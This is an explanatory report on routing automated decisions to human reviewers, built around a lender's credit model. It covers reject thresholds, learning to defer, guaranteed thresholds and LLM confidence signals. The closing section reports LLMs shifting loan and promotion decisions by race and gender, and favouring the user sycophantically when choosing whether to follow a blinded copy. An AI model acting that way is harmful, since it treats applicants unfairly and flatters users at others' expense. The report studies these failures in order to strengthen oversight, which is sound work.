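The system's decision should stand unless the officer is more likely to be right by more than four percentage points, the margin needed here to justify a review. If the officer is right 80% of the time, the system's decision should stand when it is at least 76% likely to be right. If the officer is right 54% of the time or less, escalation is never worthwhile.

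The accuracy in this formula is the officer's accuracy on the case in question. An average over all cases can be badly misleading, because applications with thin or contradictory paperwork are hard for people as well as for the system. The 2,000 applications on which the system has less than 70% confidence include 800 wrong decisions. An officer who was wrong on 5% of all 10,000 applications would make 500 mistakes. If these were spread evenly, 100 would fall among those 2,000, and escalation would cut the errors there from 800 to 100. If 400 fell there, escalation would cut the errors only to 400, for the same 40,000 dollars of officers' time.

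Escalating some applications does harm. Suppose self-employed applicants often submit accounts that hide their true income, so the system is right about them 60% of the time and the officer 55%. The system's uncertainty is high, but sending these cases to the officer costs 20 dollars each and adds errors. Deciding them more accurately requires better documents, which neither the system nor the officer has.

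Letting the more confident of the system and the officer decide each case can produce worse decisions than either would make alone, even when both report well-calibrated confidence. Suppose the officer is 90% sure on each of 1,000 applications and is right on 900. On 800 of them the system is 95% sure and right 760 times, so the system decides. On the other 200 it is 80% sure and right 160 times, so the officer decides. The officer would still be well calibrated if all 100 of their mistakes fell among those 200. The pair would then make 760 + 100 = 860 correct decisions, fewer than the officer alone (900) or the system alone (920).

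*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions. If a method of combining calibrated decision-makers never does worse than the least accurate of them, it must essentially always follow the same decision-maker, except when another is completely certain. The theorem covers only guarantees that hold for every pattern of errors, so it doesn't rule out combinations that work well in practice. To find one, the lender needs records of how the system and its officers did on the same applications.

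### When the confidence figures are wrong

All these thresholds depend on the system being well calibrated. Suppose the system is overconfident by a fixed amount $\mu$, reporting $p+\mu$ when the true probability is $p$. A threshold of $\tau$ on the reported figure works like a threshold of $\tau-\mu$ on the true one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

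When reviews are cheap, overconfidence costs more than underconfidence. In the earlier example, the officer is always right and the threshold is 96%. If the system is overconfident by five points, it escalates only decisions whose true probability of being right is below 91%. A decision with a true probability of 92% goes out unreviewed at an expected cost of 40 dollars, when a review would have cost 20. If the system is overconfident by 20 points, some decisions that are only 76% likely to be right escape review, at an expected cost of 120 dollars each. If the system is instead underconfident by five points, even a decision that is certain to be right shows up as 95%, so the lender reviews everything. But each unnecessary review wastes at most 20 dollars, however large the bias.

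Errors in a system's confidence matter only when they move a case across the threshold for human review. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the decision depends only on whether the system's answer has more than a 0.8 probability of being correct. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An engineer with limited data should therefore check calibration most carefully around the threshold.

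A single threshold is also not the best choice when the system's confidence is wrong by different amounts for different kinds of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer, so the lender would have one for approvals and one for refusals. The same problem arises between groups. Among decisions that the system rates 95% sure, perhaps 98% are right for group A and 90% for group B. With a threshold of 91%, the system would decide all of these cases itself, but an officer should read group B's because their actual accuracy is below the threshold. The lender could fix this with a separate threshold for each group, but it would then be using group membership to decide whose application a person reads.

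### Coverage against error

Raising the threshold reduces both the errors the system makes alone and its coverage. The table shows this trade-off for the lender's 10,000 applications, using invented figures that match the system's overall accuracy of 84%. Costs are in dollars.

| Escalate below | Coverage | System's errors on the cases it keeps | Total cost, officer always right | Total cost, officer wrong in 5% of cases |
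|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 100% | 1,600 of 10,000 (16%) | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 70% | 80% | 800 of 8,000 (10%) | 440,000 | 490,000 |
| 91% | 50% | 230 of 5,000 (4.6%) | 215,000 | 340,000 |
| 96% | 30% | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 185,000 | 360,000 |
| Always escalate | 0% | none | 200,000 | 450,000 |

The cheapest threshold in the table is 96% if the officer is perfect and 91% if the officer makes mistakes, as the formulas predict. The earlier threshold of 70% looks far too low at these costs. But a threshold of 91% would require 5,000 reviews a month, and the lender may not have enough staff to do them.

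The formal study of this trade-off is called selective classification, a term that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system decides case $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if its decision would be wrong and 0 otherwise. Coverage and selective risk (the error rate on the cases the system keeps) are

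$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

In the 91% row, $\phi$ is 0.5 and $R$ is 0.046. An organisation that can't assign costs to errors can work with these two quantities. A hospital might set a maximum error rate and maximise coverage within it, or fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that both versions have the same kind of solution as Chow's version with explicit costs, which is to rank the cases by expected loss and cut the list at a point that depends on the version.

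El-Yaniv and Wiener studied how a system can avoid all errors by escalating uncertain cases, assuming that a perfect rule exists and is among the candidates the system considers. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data and decides a case only when all of them agree. Since the perfect rule is one of them, a unanimous answer must be right. If the number of candidates is finite, the share of cases the system decides approaches 100% as the training data grows. If it is infinite, some distributions of cases can force the system to escalate everything, even when the candidates are as simple as straight lines.

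Agreement among the lender's 100 retrained models doesn't guarantee that they are right, because none of them has the right rule for applicants who took parental leave.

Real systems can select which cases to answer well, even if imperfectly. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) tested a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories and was wrong about 6.5% of the time. The network's answer was accepted only when its largest output probability passed a threshold. With the threshold set for an error rate of at most 5%, the network answered for 96% of the test photographs, and at 1% it answered for 79%. The actual error rates stayed below both targets. Photographs of things like cats and lorries are an easy test of this method, because nearly every picture has a clear right answer.

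An ideal ranking would put every correct decision ahead of every wrong one. The lender's system could then cover 84% of applications without a single error, whereas it makes 10% errors at 80% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace such shortfalls to five sources:

- outcomes that nobody could predict from the inputs;
- a model too simple for the task;
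- confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order;
- too little data to measure performance or set the threshold precisely;
- imperfect training, or a change in the kind of cases that arrive.

Some of the lender's shortfall comes from unpredictable outcomes. An applicant who will lose a job the year after borrowing looks the same on paper as one who won't, and no loan officer can tell them apart either.

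Rabanser and Papernot also found that recalibration does little to improve the ranking. If an engineer corrects an overconfident system by lowering every 95% to 90% and every 90% to 82%, the cases stay in the same order, and at any coverage the same applications go to an officer. The lender needs calibration to set a threshold from costs, but making fewer errors at the same coverage requires a confidence score that ranks the cases better.

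### Learning where the reviewer does better

Chow's rule looks only at the system's confidence. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that this is the wrong quantity when a fallible person takes over. In one of their examples, a skin cancer model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse at it, so the model should keep those cases despite its uncertainty. Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the system on the results of the whole arrangement, including the reviewer's decisions. With $s_i = 1$ if the system escalates case $i$ and 0 if it decides alone, training tries to minimise

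$$\sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,L_i^{\text{system}} + s_i\,\big(L_i^{\text{reviewer}} + c_r\big)\Big]$$

where each $L_i$ is the cost of that party's error on the case, or zero if it is right. Madras and colleagues proved that if the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case, this reduces to the reject option. Chow's rule is therefore the special case in which the reviewer is equally good at everything.

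*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that the best possible policy, ignoring the cost of review, is to escalate a case when the reviewer is at least as likely as the system to be right about it. This is the fallible-reviewer rule from above, but with the reviewer's accuracy varying from case to case.

Training a model to follow that policy is harder than stating it, because the objective jumps whenever a case switches between the system and the reviewer, and ordinary training needs a smooth function. Mozannar and Sontag therefore added "defer" to the list of possible answers and used a smooth substitute for the objective:

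$$-\log q_{y} \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $m$ is the reviewer's answer, and the $q$ values are the shares the model gives to each option, which add up to 1. The first term rewards a larger share for the right answer. The second rewards a larger share for "defer", but only on past cases that the reviewer got right. Suppose an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying and the officer has an 80% chance of judging the application correctly. Ideal training would give "approve" a share of 0.7/1.8 = 39%, "refuse" 17% and "defer" 44%, so the case goes to the officer. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising the substitute over all possible functions leads to the best policy.

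A simpler approach is to train one model to decide, train another to predict when the reviewer is right, and compare their confidence. Given enough data and flexible enough models, this works just as well. Mozannar and Sontag showed how it fails with simple models. In their example, the reviewer is always right on the larger of two groups, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups at once and ends up fitting neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the reviewer and use its line on the smaller group.

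Madras and colleagues tested their method on the COMPAS reoffending data and on a set of health records. In one experiment, they made the reviewer less reliable on younger defendants by flipping 30% of its decisions about them. The reviewer was less accurate overall than the model, yet the best combinations of the two beat both. The system learned to send the reviewer more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. In another experiment, with a strongly biased reviewer, they added a penalty for unequal error rates, and the system learned to defer at different rates for the two groups to offset the bias. All the reviewers were computer models with access to extra information, so the results show that the method can exploit a stable pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but not that real loan officers have such a pattern.

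Learned deferral could help the lender because it can escalate cases even when the system is confident. The model is highly confident when it refuses applicants who took parental leave, so Chow's rule doesn't escalate them. If past records show that officers judged those applicants correctly, the system could learn to escalate them. This would work only if the system can identify them, for example from the applicant's written paragraph. If the software records leave as unemployment before the model receives the application, the deferral rule can't distinguish the two either.

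The method also assumes that either the system or the person decides. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) explains that it is designed this way because people who receive a system's output as a second opinion tend to rely on it too much when it is wrong.

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 extends learning to defer to several reviewers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lets the system choose among people and other models, and strengthens the guarantees for the limited families of models that engineers train in practice. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds each expert's fee to the cost of that expert's errors. The lender, for whom an error costs 500 dollars, might have a junior officer at 20 dollars per application and a senior one at 60. On a routine application, where they are right 95% and 98% of the time, the junior costs 20 + 25 = 45 dollars and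 the senior 60 + 10 = 70. On a difficult one, where they are right 70% and 90% of the time, the junior costs 170 and the senior 110. But if the system is 80% likely to be right about that difficult application, its decision costs only 100, so it should decide the case itself.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates the right answer and each expert's chance of being right separately, instead of treating deferral as an extra answer. A higher estimate for one expert therefore no longer forces lower estimates for the others. If each expert keeps a fixed weight in training, the proven link between training error and bad decisions doesn't weaken as experts join. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers panels whose membership changes, and updates the deferral rule as cases arrive. This matters in an office where people leave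 or get better at the job.

Even with these advances, the lender needs past applications for which it knows both the officer's decision and the right answer. Ruggieri and Pugnana note in their survey of the field, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (2025), that human decisions usually exist only for a small sample. The lender also doesn't know the right answer for any applicant it refused.

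### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An organisation that doesn't trust its system's confidence figures can still choose a threshold by testing it on held-out cases, meaning labelled cases that engineers did not use in training. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed such a method for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The user picks a maximum error rate $\alpha$ and an acceptable risk $\delta$ that the method will fail. The method then finds a threshold $\lambda$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

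$$P(\text{decision is right} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Suppose the lender wants at most 5% errors among the decisions its system makes alone, accepts a 10% risk of missing that target, and has 2,000 held-out applications with known answers. The engineer starts at a very high threshold and takes these steps:

1. Count the held-out cases at or above the threshold, and how many of them the system got wrong.
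2. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still compatible with that count. Formally, this is the largest $R$ for which a system with error rate $R$ would make so few mistakes at least 10% of the time.
3. If that figure is 5% or less, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Otherwise stop, and use the last threshold that passed.

At a threshold of 96%, the sample might contain 600 cases with 18 errors. The observed error rate is 3% and the upper limit is about 4.1%, so the threshold passes. At 91%, there might be 1,000 cases with 46 errors. The observed rate of 4.6% meets the target, but the upper limit is about 5.6%, so the threshold fails. The engineer will settle on a threshold between 91% and 96% and escalate more cases than a lender with perfect knowledge would. A larger sample would reduce the number of extra escalations.

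Testing the thresholds in a fixed order prevents the increased risk of a false pass that normally comes from testing many thresholds on the same data. The first threshold that truly breaks the target has at most a 10% chance of passing, and the engineer tests lower thresholds only if that one passes. Geifman and El-Yaniv earlier used a similar guarantee but divided the permitted risk among all the thresholds they tried, which can be stricter than necessary.

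In the experiments in *Trust or Escalate*, thresholds set without the safety margin missed their target more than half the time. Jung and colleagues asked for 90% agreement with human judges on pairs of summaries and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. Treating GPT-4-turbo's confidence as accurate and accepting its judgments at 90% or above met the target in 42% of the splits. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on 500 held-out cases, with no margin, succeeded in 47.5%. Their method succeeded in 90.8%, in line with the 10% risk of failure they had allowed, and covered 55.7% of the pairs. Raising the target to 95% agreement cut coverage to 28.9%.

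"Escalate" in the title means passing a case from a cheap model to a more expensive one. The method abstains only when the strongest model is also unsure, and those are the cases that would go to a person. The models in the experiments are old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. It doesn't require a good confidence score either, although a poor one reduces coverage.

The guarantee covers the average error rate across all the cases the system keeps, so it can hide a higher error rate in one group, as good overall calibration can. The lender could run the procedure for each group separately, but each sample would be smaller and the safety margin wider, so more applications would go to officers. The method also counts errors against the sample's labels. If those labels are past officers' decisions, the method will miss any bias in them, as with the caseworkers' labels in Amsterdam.

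### When future cases differ from the sample

The proof assumes that the held-out cases and the future ones are independent draws from the same population. The lender's sample might come from a period of low unemployment. If a recession follows, people who would once have repaid begin to default, and the error rate above the threshold could rise from under 5% to 10% while the system reports the same confidence. A larger sample from that period wouldn't help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the old error rate.

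Jung and colleagues tested a moderate version of this problem by setting the threshold on conversations involving one set of chatbots and applying it to conversations involving different ones. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of splits, but at a target of 90% agreement its coverage was 32%, compared with 48% in the ordinary test. The result is encouraging for a lender that adds a new type of loan, but less so for one facing a recession, because the chatbots changed while the website and the task stayed the same.

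A system can also refuse to decide cases that look unlike its training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana call this novelty rejection, to distinguish it from rejecting cases close to the line between two answers. They cite a medical system that gives no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data. This check would catch applicants from a country where the lender has never done business, but it would miss the recession, when the applications look the same and only the repayments change. The lender would see that change only in new repayment records, and a loan can take months to go bad.

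## Experiments on confidence and consistency as warning signals

An escalation rule needs a signal that separates the system's mistakes from its correct decisions. The lender's original formula produces a score that can serve as this signal. A language model that reads an application and answers "approve" or "refuse" doesn't produce a score by default, so an engineer has to derive one from its output.

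Researchers usually grade a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the signal assigns lower confidence to a randomly chosen wrong decision than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so a badly overconfident system can still score well. Expected calibration error captures that overconfidence by measuring the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

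### How to compute each signal

Stated confidence is the simplest. The prompt asks the model for a number along with its decision, such as 85%.

Token probability measures confidence using the probabilities a language model assigns to every token it might produce next. By this measure, a model that gives "approve" a probability of 0.92 is 92% confident. For longer answers, engineers average the logarithms of the token probabilities. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a variant called P(True), in which engineers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is "True" or "False", and use the probability of "True" as the confidence.

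*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines stated confidence with token probability. The model begins to write its confidence as a decimal, and the engineer reads the probability $P(d)$ of each digit $d$ that could come next:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

If the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 7 a probability of 0.4, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 87%. The written number alone would have been in the 90s, which would have hidden the 0.4 probability on 7.

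The engineer measures agreement among repeated answers by running the same application through the system perhaps ten times, with some randomness switched on. If eight of the ten answers are approvals, the confidence is 80%.

Simple counting fails when the answers are sentences, because "irregular income" and "unstable earnings" are different words for the same objection. Semantic entropy solves this by sorting the answers into clusters with the same meaning. A second model puts two answers in one cluster if each implies the other. With $p_c$ for the share of the $k$ answers in cluster $c$, the normalised entropy is

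$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Normalized semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers agree in meaning and 1 when they all differ. Ten answers that split into groups of seven, two and one score 0.35. When the only choices are to approve or refuse, semantic entropy ranks cases in the same order as a vote count, so the lender would need it only for written assessments.

To measure agreement across rewordings, the lender does the same calculation on paraphrases of the application instead of reruns. This can show that decisions depend on phrasing when reruns don't, as with the gene lists that stayed the same on every run but changed with the prompt. But paraphrase experiments like those on medical questions measured how often answers changed, and an answer can change from wrong to right. Before using this signal to escalate cases, the lender would have to confirm on past cases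 that decisions that change when the application is reworded are wrong more often than other decisions.

### How well the signals predict errors

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), stated confidence and token probability distinguished correct answers from mistakes about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for token probability. Both AUROCs are modest. At 0.75, if one correct answer and one mistake are picked at random, the mistake gets the higher score about a quarter of the time.

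*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) is less favorable to stated confidence. It cites tests of seven frontier models in which stated confidence failed a validity standard every time, and reports that the entropy of the token probabilities from a single answer separates right answers from wrong ones much better. The disagreement may come from differences in the models, the questions or the way of asking, so good results on one system are weak evidence about another.

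Agreement seems to be the stronger signal for models that reason before answering. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) ranked these models' answers by confidence and withheld between 5% and 90% of them. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose much faster with an agreement-based score than with the alternatives, while gains from stated confidence levelled off.

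Training helps too. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, fine-tuning a model for calibration raised the AUROC of the digit-based score from 0.84 to 0.88 on familiar kinds of question. For a score based on repeated answers, it cut the calibration error from 18 points to 10 on familiar kinds of question and from 31 to 18 on unfamiliar ones. An 18-point error is still too large for a lender that needs to tell 91% from 96%.

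The signals also measure partly different things. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them in one model across 16 combinations of task and prompt. Stated confidence rose with token probability in 15 of them, but it correlated more weakly with an entropy-based measure, and often in the wrong direction.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested a simplified form of semantic entropy as a signal for escalating questions from a small model to a larger one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the signal distinguished the small model's wrong answers from its correct ones with an AUROC of 0.871. Using it to choose which questions to escalate gave accuracy up to nine points higher than escalating the same number at random.

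Entropy predicted errors equally well on a set of generated sums, but Pishehvar and colleagues found that a rule that counted the digits and operations in each sum did just as well without running any model. The entropy had only tracked how hard the question looked. Token probability did worse than chance on the same sums. A lender could run the same check by comparing its signal with a crude rule, such as escalating everyone who is self-employed or has a document missing. If the crude rule does as well, the lender doesn't need the ten reruns.

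A signal that predicts errors also may not predict whether escalation will fix them. On a set of questions about obscure facts, Pishehvar and colleagues found that the larger model often lacked the knowledge as well, so even perfect detection of the small model's errors would have gained little. Escalating a loan decision would likewise gain little if the loan officer had the same thin file as the system.

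Repeated sampling costs money on every case, including those that are never escalated. If one answer from the large model costs $\gamma$ times as much as one from the small model, then taking $k$ samples and escalating a share $r$ of the questions is cheaper than always using the large model only when

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

With ten samples and 30% escalation, the large model must cost more than 14 times as much as the small one for escalation to save money. Many pairs of models don't meet this threshold, but a person is far more expensive. If one run costs a cent and an officer's review costs 20 dollars, $\gamma$ is 2,000. Where speed matters more, *The First Token Knows* (2026) suggests measuring the entropy of the first token of a single answer as a first check that needs little compute, with a threshold calibrated for each field.

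### The length of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to write more when a problem is hard. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) used this length as the warning signal on 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, and escalated those with the longest reasoning to a person.

When reasoning length was used as the warning signal, escalating 7.5% of questions cut Qwen3 235B's error rate on the rest from about 3% to under 1%. For DeepSeek R1, escalating 20% raised accuracy on the rest from 94% to 97%. The method did not improve results for OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's training changed how o3's reasoning length relates to difficulty. A model update could therefore make the signal stop working without any visible fault.

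Longer reasoning is associated with more errors, even though making a model reason for longer usually improves its answers. Zellinger and Thomson compare this to hospitals, where patients on the strongest medicine appear to do worst because they were the sickest to begin with. Shortening the reasoning to make the warning signal look better would harm the system's decisions.

Zellinger and Thomson also put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model. It used P(True) to choose between answering the question, passing it to the reasoning model and sending it straight to the human expert. When the fast model handled 60% of questions without the reasoning model, waiting time with DeepSeek R1 fell by 37% and cost by 46%, but average accuracy on the questions the system answered fell from 96% to 91%. The time saved was less than expected because the questions that still reached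 the reasoning model were the slow ones. In all these experiments, they assumed that the human expert answers instantly and never makes mistakes.

### Disagreement among retrained models

A formula that takes only numbers gives the same answer on every rerun, so engineers have to retrain it to create disagreement. Cooper and colleagues measured self-consistency, the probability that two retrained models agree about a person, and turned it into an escalation rule. The system returns the majority decision of the retrained models if an applicant's self-consistency meets a chosen minimum, and abstains otherwise.

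With 100 models, a 95–5 split gives a self-consistency of about 0.90. A 60–40 split gives

$$1-\frac{2\times 60\times 40}{100\times 99}\approx 0.52$$

If 60 of 100 models vote one way on an applicant and 40 vote the other, two models chosen at random will agree only slightly more than half the time. Ordinary voting methods would still return the majority's answer. Cooper and colleagues set the minimum probability of agreement between two models at 0.75, which requires at least 86 of the 100 models to vote the same way.

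That rule can abstain often. On the COMPAS reoffending data, almost half the people fell below 0.75 with one common type of model. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried a second version, in which each voting model is itself a majority vote of many models. Its votes were more consistent and it abstained less, but it made more mistakes. On the income data, it misclassified about 14% of the people it decided, compared with 8% for the first version and 17% for a typical single model.

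Cooper and colleagues' most surprising finding was that, on nearly every standard dataset they tried, the gaps in error rates between groups almost vanished once they averaged over many models, even without any method for reducing bias. On COMPAS, the gap in false alarm rates between white and non-white defendants averaged about two percentage points. The result also held on 244,107 New York mortgage records, so small samples alone don't explain it. Individual models varied so widely that a researcher who trained only a few could have found serious bias or none by luck. Cooper and colleagues conclude that much published evidence of unfairness on these datasets is unreliable, and cite later work by Ko and colleagues, who found a similar effect when averaging deep neural networks.

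The finding is a strong argument against judging a whole method by testing a handful of models. It is much less reassuring for applicants, because a lender normally deploys one model, which may be unfair even though the models are fair on average. The result also covers only error rates measured against the recorded outcomes, not unequal selection rates or bias in the records themselves.

### Asking a model whether to escalate

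An organisation could ask the language model whether to act or escalate, instead of computing a signal. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real human decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and films. Each model received a case with a hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case.

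They varied the accuracy stated in the hint to find the level at which each model escalated half its cases, which they call its implicit threshold. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, so it usually went ahead even when the stated accuracy was only a few points above 50%. The threshold for GPT-5-nano, from the same family, was 91%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had thresholds above 100%, which means that the fitted line put their escalation rate above one half at every possible accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. At the lender's costs, the right threshold is 96%, so GPT-5-mini would let through thousands of decisions that an officer should see.

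They then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to estimate the accuracy it seemed to assume. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), this estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy. The method is indirect because it assumes that a model escalates only out of doubt about its accuracy, and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the hint improved. Even so, the errors were too large to dismiss. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an assumed accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its assumed accuracy was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition.

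Instructions about the penalties for errors and escalations helped, especially when the model reasoned more. The table shows how often the model chose the option with the lower penalty when the penalty for an error was four times that for an escalation.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Plus a statement of the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Plus more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
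| Plus both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning did better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model was right almost 100% of the time, even on the film data, which was not in its training set. When they removed the hint, its reasoning used a made-up accuracy, typically 75% to 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, the score fell to between 48% and 68%.

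The training had therefore taught the model to do a calculation that takes one line of ordinary code. An organisation still has to measure the accuracy figure on past cases, which is the difficult part. The hint gave the accuracy for a whole class of applicants, so the model couldn't use it to identify an unusual applicant within that class.

### Learning from several signals at once

If each signal catches different mistakes, a second model can learn how much weight to give each one. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post or video breaks the rules. They combined token probabilities, stated confidence and two flags the model could raise, one for missing evidence and one for a rule that doesn't cover the case. A simple regression, trained on past decisions with known answers, used these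 signals to estimate the probability that the language model was right.

On a set of English texts, the combination raised the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini from 0.84 to 0.93. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, whose token probabilities already worked well, the AUROC rose by less than 0.01. Results on videos in 12 languages were mixed, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68. Removing the token probabilities usually worsened results the most. Removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, so a signal that performs poorly alone can still improve the combination.

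Bachar and colleagues report that, for GPT-4o-mini on the English texts, the combination cost 38 dollars, compared with 132 for the best single signal and 127 for never escalating. But their formula counts the benefit of a caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the missed ones and then also subtracts its cost. Their published figures imply that about 95 of the 148 escalated cases were errors and that about 40 errors were missed. If each missed error and each review is counted once, the combination costs about 127 dollars. That is much less than the best single signal, which would cost about 229, but about the same as never escalating.

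Escalation saved little here because Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error. To break even, reviewers must therefore find a mistake in about two thirds of the cases they see. For the lender, a review costs only 4% as much as an error, so the same gain in detection would be worth far more.

People can also use the flags to decide how to follow up on a case. A case with missing evidence can go to a senior reviewer, while a case the rules don't cover can prompt someone to rewrite the rules. Bachar and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made the models more confident and worse calibrated. This is consistent with the gains from reasoning in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, because the models there were given an accuracy figure and only had to work out what followed from it.

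### Errors that are confident and consistent

All of these methods work best when the system's wrong answers vary from run to run. Tan and colleagues compared several signals on self-consistent errors, which stay the same on every run, and on errors that vary. They asked four small language models science and general-knowledge questions. For each wrong answer, they reran the question 15 times to tell which kind of error it was. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and datasets.

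| Signal | Errors that varied | Errors that always repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy drops the furthest, because an error that never varies has near-zero entropy and so looks at least as safe as any correct answer.

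As the models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but the number of errors they always repeated stayed level or rose slightly. Agreement therefore can't detect a growing share of the remaining errors. An organisation that upgrades its model but keeps the same escalation rule may see fewer errors overall, while the rule catches a smaller fraction of them.

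The probes in the table are small networks trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. They need access to that activity and many labelled examples, and they did worse on a dataset they were not trained on. Adding a second model helped because different models repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer.

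Disagreement between two different models is therefore a promising trigger for escalating a case to a person, but it can miss mistakes that both models learned from the same data. Two credit models trained on the lender's own records will repeat the same mistake about parental leave, even though language models trained on different texts may well disagree about a fact.

### A copy that can't see race or gender

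A trigger can also compare the system's decision with the one it makes when some information is missing. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 65 scenarios about decisions such as loans and promotions. They made eight versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and a blinded version that omitted gender and race and used "they".

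Adding race and gender shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds of a favourable answer by an average of 3.85 in either direction, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. For Qwen2.5-7B the average shift was 1.34, a factor of about four. The average shift from the blinded answer grew to 9.24 for GPT-4.1 and 5.46 for Qwen when the models were told to answer as if they didn't know the person's race and gender. Like people, the models couldn't reliably work out what they would have decided without a fact they had already seen.

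Unlike a person, a model can be run again without the information that could bias it. Christian and Mazor gave two models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. The models used it in at most about a third of cases, and Qwen left gendered pronouns in most of its requests. But when the researchers supplied the answer from a properly blinded copy, both models nearly always followed it, and their decisions no longer significantly favoured any group.

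Christian and Mazor used the copy to correct decisions, but didn't test disagreement as a trigger for human review. The lender could build such a trigger by using ordinary software to remove names, pronouns and other signs of group membership from each application. The model would then decide both versions, and any case where the decisions differed would go to an officer. The trigger could catch a decision that is confident and the same on every rerun, because it doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty.

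The lender's software should make the comparison itself, because a model that chooses when to overrule its blinded copy can bring the bias back. In a second experiment, on disputes between the user and another person, both models followed the blinded copy more often when it sided with the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when it sided with the user and 76% of the time when it sided with the other person.

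Removing race and gender also changes the wording, which would reverse some decisions even in an unbiased model. Suppose blinding reverses 8% of the lender's 10,000 decisions and harmless rewording reverses 6%. Perhaps 600 of the 800 cases sent to the officers would then be due to the model's sensitivity to phrasing. Those decisions are unstable and may deserve a review, but the lender shouldn't report all 800 cases as discrimination.

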